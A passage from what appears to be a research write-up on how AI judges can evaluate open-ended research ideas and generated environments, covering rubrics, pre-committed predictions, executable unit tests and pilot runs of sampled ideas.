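A judge can check the final answer to a mathematics problem by solving the problem independently and comparing results, since only one answer is correct. This check doesn't work for new research ideas. Many different ideas can be good responses to the same request, so a mismatch with the judge's own idea doesn't show whether the candidate's idea is good. A match could even count against the candidate, since an idea that another model produces straight away may be obvious.

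Parts of the method may still work for judging proposals. Before reading a proposal's claims, the judge could search for the problem and list the closest earlier work, or write down what a strong solution must show. It could also predict the result of a planned experiment before reading the proposal's prediction. Zhou suggests committed rubrics and executable tests as future work for open-ended tasks. These are all suggestions, and none has the mathematical guarantee above, because someone still has to judge whether the proposal meets the criteria.

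### Executing the work

Running code replaces the judge's opinion with a result for the properties that the test measures. In Zhou's programming experiment, unit tests caught failures that several judges had accepted. For a generated environment, a test can show whether the code runs and whether an agent learns the task. The test should come from outside the generator where possible.

Research ideas take much more work to execute, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang showed, so a loop that produces hundreds can't test them all this way. A practical proposal is to run small pilots of a random sample from each round, along with some of the highest-scoring ideas. The random sample provides an estimate of how quality changes over time and a baseline for checking whether the high-scoring ideas deserve their scores.

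Establishing that a method is new still requires a search of earlier research, with an expert to check the closest matches. Executing the method can't establish novelty, because a method that works may already exist.
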